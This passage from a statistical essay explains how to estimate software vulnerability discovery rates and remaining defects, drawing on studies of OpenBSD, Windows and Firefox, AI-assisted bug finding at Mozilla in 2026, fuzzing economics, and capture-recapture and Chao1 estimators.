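The Laplace test checks for a trend without requiring a value for a. If the rate is constant, the average find should come about halfway through the observation period. The test measures how far the real average is from that point:

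u = (t̄ − T/2) / (T√(1/(12n)))

Here T is the length of the period, n is the number of finds and t̄ is the average time from the start of the period to each find. A value below −1.96 indicates a statistically significant fall at the 95 percent level. In the invented 200-defect example, finds that followed the curve exactly would give −1.6 after six months, which is inconclusive, and −4.0 after twelve, which is a clear fall.

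Detecting a decline is still easier than estimating how many defects remain. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) proves that the standard estimates of the model's parameters do not converge on the true values, even if observation continues forever. One reason is that the model allows only a finite number of discoveries, so extra years eventually add almost no data.

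Windows XP, which Microsoft released in October 2001, is a real example of the problem. Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted several models to its 88 then-known vulnerabilities, whose cumulative count had risen in nearly a straight line. The Goel-Okumoto model, which has a finite total, and a logarithmic model, whose total grows without limit, both fitted quite well. Windows 95 was near the end of its life by then, and its 50 known vulnerabilities closely followed the S-shape of the logistic model.

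Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, could find no systematic validation of these models by anyone other than the people who proposed them. *An empirical methodology to evaluate vulnerability discovery models* (2014) compares the models on data from popular web browsers. The simplest linear model was the best choice for the first 6 to 12 months after a release, and logistic models did better after that. An analyst with less than a year of data should therefore be wary of using a fitted curve to predict where discovery will level off.

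### Rescorla's search for depletion

In the mid-2000s, two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether discoveries were using up the stock of vulnerabilities. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, the forerunner of the NVD, to examine whether the effort spent finding and publishing vulnerabilities was improving software.

Software changes between releases, but any one release has a fixed set of vulnerabilities on the day it ships. Rescorla chose four releases, counted the vulnerabilities found in each quarter and fitted a straight line to the counts. The p-value in the table is the probability of a slope at least as far from zero as the fitted one if the true discovery rate is constant.

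| Release | Vulnerabilities | Change in quarterly finds, per quarter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 (1996) | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 (1996) | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 (2000) | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 (2000) | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

None of the slopes was statistically significant. The Goel-Okumoto model showed no significant decline either, and it could not be fitted to the Windows NT counts because they were too irregular. The Laplace test became significant only at the very end of each series, where Rescorla considered the data too incomplete to trust.

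The results for the two newer systems are weaker evidence of a constant rate than they seem. Red Hat's series contains only 51 finds over about 11 quarters. The fitted slope implies a steep decline, from about eight finds a quarter to fewer than two, but there were too few finds to distinguish that decline from chance. Rescorla's argument depends mostly on the series for Windows NT and Solaris, which lasted nearly seven years, contained twice as many finds and showed almost no decline.

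He also grouped 1,391 vulnerabilities by the year of the earliest affected release. Of the groups for 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group had a clear downward trend. When he pooled all the vulnerabilities, the fitted curves implied that people found half of them within two to three years. He thought this overstated the depletion, since a recent program can't yet have any old vulnerabilities in the record.

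Rescorla said he couldn't rule out a constant rate, and that more precise data might reveal effects his study was too small to detect. His only measure of search effort was the number of finds, which was the quantity he was trying to explain. When he moved the publication dates back by two months to allow for slow data entry, the decline for 2000 became significant as well. He took this sensitivity to small changes as a sign that such declines were artefacts of the analysis.

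### The decline in OpenBSD's original code

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) looked for a decline in the discovery rate in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security, because they thought a decline was most likely there. They reasoned that if OpenBSD had no decline, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. But a decline in OpenBSD is only weak evidence of one in ordinary software.

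"Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?" examined 140 vulnerabilities found in OpenBSD between May 1998 and November 2005. It used old versions of the source code to determine when each one was introduced. Of the 140, 87 were already present in version 2.3, the starting point of the study, and 53 arrived with later code. The study counted a vulnerability as discovered on the date of its first report or first repair, whichever came earlier.

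The number of defects found in the original code fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap. The Laplace test also showed a significant decline by the end of the sixth year.

Ozment and Schechter's counts for each version show how much the separation matters. The table below groups the discoveries by the version that was current when they were made. It leaves out version 3.0 so that both rows cover seven releases, which came about six months apart.

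| Current version when found | In original code | In later code | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 2.9 | 55 | 18 | 73 |
| 3.1 to 3.7 | 29 | 31 | 60 |

If the rate were constant, the drop in the total from 73 to 60 would be 1.1 standard deviations, well within the range of chance. The drop from 55 to 29 would be 2.8 standard deviations. Someone who had only the totals would probably have concluded, like Rescorla, that there was no clear trend.

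Most of the vulnerabilities found were in the original code because it still made up most of the system. At least 61 percent of the lines in version 3.7 had not changed since version 2.3. Vulnerabilities in the original code also took a long time to find, with a median of at least 2.6 years from the start of the study.

Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models and found only one acceptable, Musa's logarithmic model. It gave estimates that the discovery rate had dropped from 0.051 to 0.024 vulnerabilities per day and that people had found 67.6 percent of the original vulnerabilities. The percentage deserves less trust than the rates because, as Alhazmi and Malaiya point out, the logarithmic model in its usual form has no finite total. Calculating a percentage therefore requires an extra assumption about where discovery stops.

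Ozment and Schechter caution that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. Some outside suppliers also fixed several flaws in one patch without giving details. Ozment and Schechter had to count each such patch as one vulnerability, which they say may have made the decline look faster than it was.

### Why the two studies disagree

Sample size can't explain the whole disagreement, because Rescorla had more finds for Windows NT and for Solaris than Ozment and Schechter had for OpenBSD's original code. Ozment and Schechter blamed his data from ICAT, which sometimes failed to list old versions of a program that a newly found vulnerability also affected. But in his test of single releases, this error would mostly remove late finds and create a false decline, so it can't explain why he found no decline in Windows NT.

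Ozment and Schechter, as well as Alhazmi and Malaiya, credit Rescorla with a significant result for Red Hat Linux 6.2. The edition of his paper that covers Red Hat Linux 7.0 has no significant slope for any of its four systems, so they were probably citing a different edition.

Attention is a more likely explanation. Rescorla suggested that discoveries may have increased at first because more people were using the programs. If interest in Windows NT grew while its stock of undiscovered vulnerabilities shrank, the two effects could have cancelled out. In OpenBSD, searchers may have lost interest in old code, or developers who prioritized security may have removed vulnerabilities faster than was possible in other systems. The decline in discoveries in OpenBSD's original code is well supported, but it is less certain that depletion caused the decline, because neither study measured search effort.

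### A longer study that corrects for size

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities for OpenBSD and 1,630 for Firefox and dated them by line tracing. When a vulnerability's traced lines came from several releases, they calculated one lifetime from the latest release and another from the earliest.

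For each release, Shi and colleagues calculated the number of vulnerabilities per million lines of code in the whole system, in the new code and in the code inherited from the previous release. These figures measure the stock of known vulnerabilities in a release, including those found later. The density for the whole system fell almost continuously in OpenBSD and followed a similar pattern in Firefox. The density in new code fluctuated without a clear trend. They concluded that both systems had become more secure over time, although today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code.

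Truncation probably explains part of the decline in the most recent releases, since a quarter of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities lasted more than 1,156 days, even when counted from the latest date each could have been introduced. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the true density of the last releases may be higher, so the earlier part of the decline is better evidence.

Vulnerability density can also fall when the number of vulnerabilities doesn't. If a system doubles in size and the new code contains no vulnerabilities, its density halves, but attackers have just as many to exploit. Firefox's density was almost ten times OpenBSD's for most of the first nine years of each record. Some of that gap may come from differences in search effort, since Shi and colleagues note that Firefox has more users and probably attracts more people looking for vulnerabilities.

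### The quiet period after release

If people find easy vulnerabilities first, discovery should be fastest just after a release. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, using 700 releases of 38 widely used products, including operating systems, browsers and server programs. They counted only vulnerabilities with a demonstrated working attack. For each release, they compared the time from release to the discovery of the first vulnerability with the time from the first discovery to the second.

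The first wait was longer than the second in 431 of the 700 releases (62 percent). The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. A constant discovery rate would make the first wait longer about half the time, and depletion would tend to make it shorter. The result instead suggests that the rate rises after release. However, the releases are not independent observations, because one vulnerability can affect several versions of a product.

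Clark and colleagues attribute the quiet period mainly to the time searchers need to learn a new system. They found that 77 percent of the first vulnerabilities also affected earlier versions. Searchers had missed these before, so they were probably not the easiest to find. By itself, this percentage is weak evidence for the explanation, since a release made mostly of old code will have mostly old vulnerabilities. A stronger clue is that the ratio of waits was almost twice as high when the first vulnerability was new to that version as when it came from older code.

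The median quiet period was 115 days for open-source releases and 98 days for closed-source ones, so being able to read the source code did not shorten it.

Clark and colleagues suggest three ways a first discovery could speed up the second. The second flaw may resemble the first, searchers may reuse the tools they built, or news of a weakness may attract more people. The last is a change in attention rather than familiarity, and they left the causes to future work. Their data show that discovery often speeds up after release, but not how much of the speedup comes from people learning the code.

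The quiet period also depends on leaving out vulnerabilities that were already public when a release came out, which made up about a fifth of the first vulnerabilities. When Clark and colleagues included them, the median wait for the first vulnerability fell to 83 days and the median ratio fell to 1.0, as a constant rate would produce. So people may be slow to discover new flaws in a release that attackers can already exploit through old ones.

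Microsoft's comparison of Windows Vista with Windows XP shows how this can mislead. People found 66 vulnerabilities in Vista in its first year and 119 in XP over the same period, and Microsoft credited its secure development process with the 45 percent reduction. But XP had been on sale for about six years by then, and people had found only 28 vulnerabilities in its own first year. Comparing the two products at the same age reverses the result, although people may also have been searching harder by the time Vista appeared.

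A company that launches a new serving engine and receives few reports in the first four months has therefore learned little about its quality.

### Following cohorts of code

Most companies add code continually, so their software as a whole is never a fixed code base. The solution is to split the code into cohorts by the date it was added and follow each one separately, as Ozment and Schechter did with OpenBSD's original code.

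In an invented example, an AI company adds the same amount of code to its training stack every year. Each year's code introduces 100 defects, and engineers find 40 percent of each cohort's remaining defects every year, including the year they write the code.

| Invented finds | Year 1 code | Year 2 code | Year 3 code | Year 4 code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40 | – | – | – | 40 |
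| Year 2 | 24 | 40 | – | – | 64 |
| Year 3 | 14 | 24 | 40 | – | 78 |
| Year 4 | 9 | 14 | 24 | 40 | 87 |

The total more than doubles even though engineers are steadily clearing every cohort. It would eventually level off at 100 a year, equal to the number of new defects. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the search was achieving nothing.

To do this with real records, an analyst should:

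1. Date each defect by the change that introduced it, and use the same tracing rule throughout. Automated tracing is too imprecise for narrow cohorts, which require tracing by hand.
2. Make the cohorts large enough. If the rate halves between the first and second halves of a record, about 35 finds give an even chance of detecting the decline at the 95 percent level, and about 70 give an 80 percent chance.
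3. Compare cohorts at the same age and over the same length of time.
4. Record how much of each cohort's code is still in use, because finds also decline when engineers delete or replace old code.
5. Record how much time people spent searching each cohort. Searchers often prefer new code, which would make an old cohort look depleted when people had merely stopped examining it.

It is best to set the cohorts and the observation period before looking at the results, because a small change in the data can easily create a significant trend, as Rescorla found with the 2000 group.

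Cohorts also improve forecasts. In the invented company, about 52 finds in year 5 should come from the four existing cohorts and another 40 from code added that year, for a total of 92. More than two-fifths of the predicted finds are therefore in code that nobody has written yet, so the forecast will be wrong if the company suddenly speeds up development.

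## Correcting the rate for how hard people searched

Search effort, which neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter measured, is one of three quantities that determine how many defects people should expect to find:

expected finds ≈ N × p × E

Here N is the number of latent defects, p is the probability that one unit of effort finds a given defect, and E is the number of units. If a system has 1,000 latent defects and an hour of search has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding each one, 200 hours should find about 20 of them.

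The formula works only when p × E is small, because people can't discover the same defect twice. With 20,000 hours, it predicts 2,000 finds in a system that has only 1,000 defects. The exact formula is N(1 − (1 − p)^E), which gives about 865. When p × E is small, it roughly equals the detection sensitivity of the whole search.

A count of finds can't separate the three quantities, as these invented searches show.

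| Invented search | Latent defects | Chance of finding each, per hour | Hours | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.00025 | 200 | 20 |
| B | 4,000 | 0.000025 | 200 | 20 |
| C | 4,000 | 0.0001 | 50 | 20 |

Knowing the hours distinguishes C from the other two, but A and B still look the same. Doubling their hours would double the finds in both. Their counts diverge only once people have found a noticeable share of A's defects. After 4,000 hours, people would have found about 253 defects in A and 381 in B. Effort data are necessary for estimating the latent stock, but even perfect records of the hours can't reveal it after a short search.

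### Firefox before and after April 2026

Mozilla charted its monthly security fixes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, and Willison (2026) lists the figures in a blog post of the same title. In 2025 there were between 17 and 31 fixes a month, with a mean of 21.5. Under a constant-rate Poisson model the variance should equal the mean. The actual variance was 17.7, so the model fitted well.

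An analyst using that model in December 2025 would have expected between 13 and 31 fixes in about 96 percent of months. The analyst would have forecast 258 fixes for all of 2026, with a 95 percent range of roughly 213 to 303.

| Month in 2026 | Security fixes | Multiple of the 2025 average | Standard deviations above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 25 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| February | 61 | 2.8 | 8.5 |
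| March | 76 | 3.5 | 11.8 |
| April | 423 | 19.7 | 86.6 |

Under the model, the chance of 61 or more fixes in a month is less than one in a billion. By the end of April, Mozilla had shipped 585 fixes, nearly twice the top of the range for the full year.

Of April's 423 fixes, 271 were for bugs that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, had found and that Mozilla announced with Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41 more. Mozilla found the other 111 internally and divides them roughly into thirds: bugs that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in other releases, bugs found by other AI models, and bugs found by other techniques, mainly fuzzing (automated testing with large numbers of generated inputs).

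By this breakdown, Mozilla's AI search produced about 345 of the fixes. The remaining 78 or so are more than three times the 2025 average for all sources combined, so the increase wasn't limited to the AI search. Mozilla also mentions a marked rise in outside reports over the preceding months.

Mozilla gives severity ratings only for the 271 announced bugs. It rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low, so the search was not just finding trivial mistakes that earlier searchers had ignored. Mozilla assigns a high rating based on symptoms such as certain memory errors, even if nobody has built a working attack, and an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to take over the browser. Without similar ratings for 2025, we can't tell whether the typical bug became more or less serious.

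April's fixes equalled almost 20 months of fixes at the 2025 rate of 21.5 a month. Developers can't have introduced most of these bugs in a few weeks, and Mozilla's published examples include one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. Hundreds of them were probably in the code throughout 2025, when the monthly count was steady. That count was compatible with several hundred undiscovered bugs or many thousands.

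Since the stock can't have changed much between January and April, p × E must have risen about twentyfold. Mozilla credits more capable models and better techniques for directing them, which raise p. It also ran the search on many virtual machines at once, which raises E. Mozilla hasn't published the machine time or spending, so each factor's share of the increase is unknown.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mythos Preview led to about twelve times as many, but that doesn't mean it was twelve times as good at finding bugs, because Mozilla built its own search system between the two efforts and the two searches may have differed in size.

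### Has the stock in Firefox started to run out?

After April, the evidence comes from single releases. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) gives no total. Neither does the next edition, by Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), though it mentions that many recent releases contained more security fixes.

| Firefox release | Date in 2026 | Entries for single bugs | Grouped entries |
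|---|---|---|---|
| 153 | 21 July | 60 | 3 |
| 154 | 18 August | 54 | 4 |
| 159 | 27 October | 167 | 0 |
| 160 | 10 November | More than 100 | Not reported |
| 160.0.1 | 17 November | 2 | 0 |

Mozilla's July (2026) and August (2026) advisories don't show how many bugs the grouped entries contain, so they give no total. But Mozilla was still grouping most of its own finds, so the single entries came mostly from outsiders. Each release had more than 50 single entries, compared with 41 outside reports fixed in all of April. Outsiders were therefore still finding many bugs in the summer.

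By October, Mozilla had stopped grouping the memory bugs it found internally, as it explains in *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026). This change partly explains the jump from 58 entries in August to 167 in late October. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) credits 102 of the 167 to Mozilla, 41 to OpenAI and 24 to independent researchers. For Firefox 160, Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026) gives only a rounded figure of more than 100.

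Together, those two releases contained at least 267 fixes. They came out two weeks apart and each covered about two weeks, so the total is roughly a month's output. It is about twelve times the 2025 average but less than two-thirds of April's total. Small updates between the main releases may add a few more fixes.

The drop from April could be an early sign that bugs are running out, but April may also have included the results of a first sweep through old code, or Mozilla may have searched less since then. OpenAI's 41 finds, all of which Mozilla rated as high severity, are evidence that more than a few bugs remained, because Mozilla had already been scanning Firefox with AI for more than half a year. Of the 41, 34 came from Codex Security, an OpenAI tool that had no credited finds in Firefox 158 two weeks earlier. But some of these bugs may have been in recent code.

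The two fixes listed in Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026) don't show whether undiscovered vulnerabilities are running out, because that release was a minor update only a week after Firefox 160.

### Chrome, Oracle and Microsoft

Other large vendors had similar jumps in July 2026. According to Business Standard, Google fixed 433 vulnerabilities in one Chrome update, compared with 11 in an equivalent update a year earlier. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449, up from 309. Microsoft disclosed 642, nearly five times its total for July 2025.

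Google itself reported 401 (93 percent) of the 433 Chrome vulnerabilities. The other 32 alone are almost three times the previous year's total. Doug Turner, Chrome's director of engineering, attributes the rise to better AI models and a corresponding investment, so p and E apparently rose together here too. Business Standard does not give the share of vulnerabilities that Oracle or Microsoft reported themselves.

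Chrome's 39-fold increase is much less precise than it appears. If the baseline of 11 is a Poisson count, the underlying average could plausibly be from 5.5 to 20 per update, and the true increase from about 22-fold to 79-fold. News reports also tend to pick out record-breaking updates, so the increase looks larger than it would if averaged over several months. Oracle and Microsoft each fix many products at once, so their totals aren't rates for any one program. The jumps are good evidence that search changed across the industry, but a forecaster shouldn't treat any of the ratios as a typical multiplier.

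In April, Mozilla's own searches led to 90 percent of Firefox's fixes, and Google's share for Chrome was similar. If vendors find most defects even in browsers that anyone can download and study, the discovery rate for a private training stack will depend almost entirely on how hard its owner searches.

### The cost of each further find

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied whether searching twice as hard with automated testing finds twice as many defects. They ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. One set of 25 programs contained known vulnerabilities, so they could measure when the fuzzer found each one. For the other programs, they used crashes and how much of the code the tests reached.

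The larger searches were simulated rather than run on thousands of real machines. To simulate twice as many machines, the simulation halved the time at which each event occurred. This assumes that machines share their progress instantly and without overhead, so real machines would do worse.

The results follow two patterns:

- Finding the same bugs faster is cheap. With 512 machines instead of one, the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to less than a minute.
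- Finding additional bugs in the same time is expensive. Each doubling of the machines added about the same number of finds, so a steady increase in finds requires exponential growth in machines. In some programs even that was not enough to keep code coverage rising steadily.

To illustrate the second pattern, suppose Google multiplied its machines by 100 and found five new critical bugs. An attacker who used the same fuzzer after Google had fixed them would need about another hundredfold increase to find five more.

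Böhme and Falk explain the patterns with a version of the exact formula in which each defect has its own probability:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n]

S(n) is the expected number of defects found after n tests, and pᵢ is the chance that a single test finds defect i. If all the probabilities are equal, S(n) reduces to the formula at the start of the section. The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of defects found when a few defects are easy to find and a great many are very hard, as in a power-law distribution. Böhme and Falk infer this distribution from the shape of their results and note that the pattern would not hold if every defect were equally easy to find.

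Suppose one test has a 1 in 2 chance of finding the easiest defect and a 1 in 4 chance of finding the next, with the chance halving for each defect after that. Then 1,000 tests would find about 10 defects, and a million tests would find about 20. The number of defects found per test would fall about 500-fold even though the code was the same.

Dividing finds by effort can mislead, because it makes a heavily searched system look much safer than a lightly searched one. It is better to compare the two at equal effort, for example by counting the finds in each system's first 1,000 hours of search. If the systems received very different amounts of search, the analyst can plot cumulative finds against the logarithm of effort and compare the curves where they overlap.

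### Better methods

The last formula also helps distinguish two kinds of improvement. If a new tool makes every defect ten times as easy to find, the result is about the same as using ten times as many machines. The company moves further along the same curve at lower cost. If the tool mainly helps with defects that the old method almost never found, it creates a new curve, and the company can't use the old record to estimate how many defects the tool will find.

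The Firefox case seems to be mostly of the second kind. Even if doubling the number of fuzzing machines had added 20 bugs a month (an invented and probably generous figure), adding 400 would have taken 20 doublings, or about a million times as many machines. Mozilla's published examples fit this. One involved a table setting that fuzzers had missed for years, and another was in code that people inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively. Several others let an attacker escape from the protected process that displays web pages, a kind of bug Mozilla describes as very hard to find by fuzzing. Mozilla published only 12 examples and chose them somewhat arbitrarily, so they don't show how many of the 271 bugs fuzzers would have missed.

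Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, puts more weight on cost. Jacobs reports in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* that Holley thinks intensive fuzzing or an elite researcher could in principle have found the same bugs. This may be true, but "in principle" could include searches that nobody would pay for. A forecast depends on what people can find with the time and money they will actually spend, and AI search greatly expanded what they can find.

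The new curve will probably flatten as well, because AI search should also find the easier bugs first. But Böhme and Falk tested fuzzers, and their results may not carry over to models that reason about code. Firefox's record doesn't show how far along the new curve Mozilla is.

### False reports, triage and disclosure

A report enters the record only after someone has triaged it, which includes confirming that the bug is real, comparing it with known bugs and judging its severity. Mozilla points out that anyone can easily prompt a model to report a problem, while checking the report is slow and laborious. In its own early experiments, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false reports for the approach to be practical on a large scale.

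The number of recorded finds can fall even when searchers are finding just as much. In a hypothetical project, the maintainers have 200 hours a month for triage and need two hours per report, so they can check 100. They receive 300 reports, of which 120 describe real bugs, but 30 of those 120 duplicate earlier reports. If the maintainers pick reports at random, they will confirm about 30 new bugs. The next month, they receive the same mix of reports plus 300 more false ones. They still check 100, but only about 15 of those describe real, new bugs. The recorded rate has halved, although the software and the number of real bugs reported have not changed.

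Mozilla's current system avoids much of this problem by having the model write and run a test that demonstrates each suspected bug. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told an interviewer that the results contain "almost no false positives", according to TechRadar. Mozilla hasn't published an error rate, and his remark doesn't apply to reports from outsiders.

Handling real bugs also takes time. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Executives at other large companies told Holley that they expected to reassign thousands of engineers for months, and he warned that many open-source maintainers couldn't handle the volume. A small volunteer project may record fewer defects than Firefox because it has nobody to process them, which matters when a reference class mixes projects with very different resources.

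Mozilla's monthly series also uses release dates, and the 271 announced fixes all shipped in one release, so a chart by discovery date would have a lower and wider peak. Mozilla keeps detailed bug reports private for months after a fix, so outsiders must wait before trying to reconstruct the discovery dates.

The release schedule also matters. Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité* notes that Mozilla has released a new version every two weeks since September. Firefox 153 and 154 came out four weeks apart. Halving the interval would halve the number of fixes per release even if the daily rate stayed the same.

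### What to ask for, and what to do without it

An analyst who has access to a company's records should ask for:

- staff hours, machine time and spending on AI models for each month, separated by search method;
- the parts of the code that each search covered, including searches that found nothing;
- the dates on which the company changed its tools, models or instructions;
- every report received, including duplicates and false reports, with the dates of receipt, confirmation and repair;
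- the hours available for triage and the number of unchecked reports at the end of each month.

Total spending is a poor measure of how hard people searched. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* divides the cost of fuzzing into one-time setup, each run, and the handling of each bug. Only the cost of runs reflects the amount of searching. A company that spends heavily on setup in January and on handling bugs in April may have searched equally hard in both months, even if its total spending differed.

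Records of failed searches can show that a fix removed a whole group of defects. In Mozilla's logs, the models tried many times to escape the browser's protections by a route that outside researchers had used before. The attempts failed because Mozilla had changed the design to block that route. Without the logs, finding no such defects could equally have meant that nobody had looked for them.

If there are no data on search effort, the analyst can look for dated signs that the search changed, such as a new tool, a bug bounty or a sudden increase in the number of people reporting bugs. The analyst should split the record at those dates and not fit a trend across them. For Firefox, the natural split is February 2026, when Anthropic sent Mozilla its first set of AI-discovered bugs.

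The forecast should then give one figure for searching the same way and another for changing the method. Suppose a company found 40 defects last year and has no record of how hard it searched. If it keeps searching the same way, it should find about 40 next year, with a range of roughly 22 to 58. If it adopts AI search, public cases offer only a rough guide. Firefox's fixes were about three times the old rate in February and March and about twelve times in the two autumn releases, and the July totals at Oracle and Microsoft were nearly five times those of a year earlier. Multiplying 40 by three to twelve would give 120 to 480 defects.

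Anyone planning repairs needs both forecasts and the change in the company's search that would lead from one to the other. Averaging the forecasts, with an invented 25 percent chance of a fivefold increase, gives 80 finds, which is too high if the company doesn't change its search and too low if it does.

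## Estimating how many defects remain unfound

A second search of the same code can help estimate how many defects remain, which search hours alone can't do. The more defects there are, the less often two teams will find the same ones. Unlike growth models, methods based on this overlap don't need the discovery rate to be falling.

### Comparing two searches

Capture-recapture began as a way to count animals. Biologists catch some of the fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch more fish and see what share carries a mark. In software, the defects on the first team's list correspond to the marked fish.

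Suppose a system has N defects. Team A finds n₁ of them, team B finds n₂, and m defects are on both lists. If B's chance of finding a defect doesn't depend on whether A found it, then B should find about the same share of A's defects as of all defects:

m / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

In an invented case, team A finds 40 defects, team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. B found 12 of A's 40, or 30 percent, so B's 30 finds should be about 30 percent of the total. That gives an estimated total of 40 × 30 / 12, or 100 defects. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different defects, which leaves about 42 unfound.

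The estimate is less precise than it looks. If the system has 100 defects and the teams search independently, the overlap will be between 8 and 16 about 95 percent of the time. An overlap of 8 would give an estimate of 150 defects with 88 still unfound, and an overlap of 16 would give 75 with 21 still unfound. With no overlap, the formula gives no finite estimate.

Both teams have to search the same version of the code. If engineers repair the defects A found before B starts, B can't find them, and the estimate will be far too high. A company that repairs defects immediately can still use the method if it gives B an unrepaired copy. Somebody also has to match the two lists carefully, since two reports may describe the same mistake in different words. Overlooking four of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 150.

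### When both teams favour the same defects

Defects that are easy for one team to find are usually easy for the other. The next table shows an invented system in which both teams find easy defects more often than hard ones, but search independently within each group.

| Invented figures | Defects | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
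| Hard | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 | 150 |
| All | 180 | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again estimates 100 defects, with 42 unfound. But the system actually has 180 defects, so 122 are unfound. Most of the overlap comes from the easy defects, which makes the search look more thorough than it was.

In general, the true total divided by the estimate is about

1 + c / (p₁ × p₂)

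where p₁ and p₂ are the teams' average chances of finding a defect, and c is the covariance between their chances across all defects. Covariance is positive when both teams tend to find the same defects. In this example the ratio is 1.8.

Estimating the easy and hard defects separately would give the right answer, but the analyst would need a way to classify them that doesn't depend on who found them. The estimate for the hard group would also depend on just two defects found more than once.

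Specialization has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If A mostly searches the reward code and B mostly searches the serving code, their findings will overlap little even if each team has found nearly everything in its own area. People who look for vulnerabilities do specialize. In *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues studied 4,756 CVE entries from Mozilla's software, Apache, PHP and the Linux kernel. About 80 percent of the reports came from 20 percent of the reporters, and the productive reporters concentrated on particular projects and types of flaw.

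Two teams that use the same AI model are likely to be strongly biased towards finding the same defects. If they find 40 and 30 defects, with 27 in common, the formula estimates a total of about 44, only one more than the 43 they have already found between them. But the system could have 100 defects or 10,000, because the overlap mostly shows how consistently the model finds the same ones. Repeated runs of one model can help estimate how many defects that model would eventually find. To learn about the rest, a company needs a search that works differently, such as manual review or a model with different strengths.

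### The chance that the next find is new

Often there are no two separate searches to compare, only a series of reports, some of which repeat earlier ones. The Good-Turing estimator uses these repeats to estimate the chance that the next report will describe a new defect:

U ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of reports, and f₁ is the number of singletons, or defects reported exactly once. This works because, if we shuffle the reports, the last one describes a defect that isn't in any of the others only if that defect is a singleton. The chance of this is f₁/n, which should be close to the chance that one more report would describe a new defect.

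Suppose a company receives 50 valid reports about 36 different defects. People reported 26 defects once, 6 twice and 4 three times. The chance that the next valid report describes a new defect is about 26/50, or 52 percent.

The Chao1 estimator turns the same counts into an estimate of the total:

N ≈ S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

S is the number of different defects found so far, and f₂ is the number reported exactly twice. The invented company has an estimated 36 + 0.98 × 26²/12, or about 91 defects, so about 55 remain unfound. Statisticians usually treat this estimate as a lower bound, because defects that are extremely hard to find barely affect how many are reported once or twice.

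Both calculations need the duplicates. If the company deletes them, all 36 defects look like singletons. The chance of a new find then appears to be 100 percent, and Chao1 fails because f₂ is zero.

### Software testing as species discovery

Ecologists use these estimators to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied them to software testing by treating each test input as a caught animal and the program's behaviour on that input as its species. A fuzzer collects the inputs, and a checking tool identifies the species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that the same approach can work for bugs or covered lines of code.

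Böhme's main example is a week-long test of libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images. He used the fuzzer AFL and a tool that makes the program crash when certain memory errors occur. He defined a species as a path through the program combined with whether the input caused a crash. The next table includes totals calculated by applying Chao1 to his counts.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours | After 7 days |
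|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million | 973 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | About 5,090 | 5,392 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 | – |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 | – |
| Chance that the next input is new | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million | – |
| Estimated total paths | About 6,370 | About 5,200 | 5,408 |

The test found no crashes in a week. Since a crash would count as a new species, the chance that the next input causes one can't be higher than the chance that it reveals a new species. After 24 hours, the estimated upper limit was 8 in 10 million. Böhme calls this the residual risk. It is a statistical estimate and doesn't prove that the program is safe.

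The limit applies to a single input, and AFL was testing about 125 million inputs a day. At that speed, a limit of 8 in 10 million still allows for roughly 95 new paths in the next day, any of which could lead to a crash.

Böhme's approach makes no assumption about the number of species or how common each one is. Its central hypothesis is that the rare species found so far hold almost all the information about the undiscovered ones. The simplest version also assumes that each input belongs to one species and that the probability of hitting each species stays the same throughout the test. AFL violates the last assumption by design, because it creates new inputs by altering earlier ones that increased coverage.

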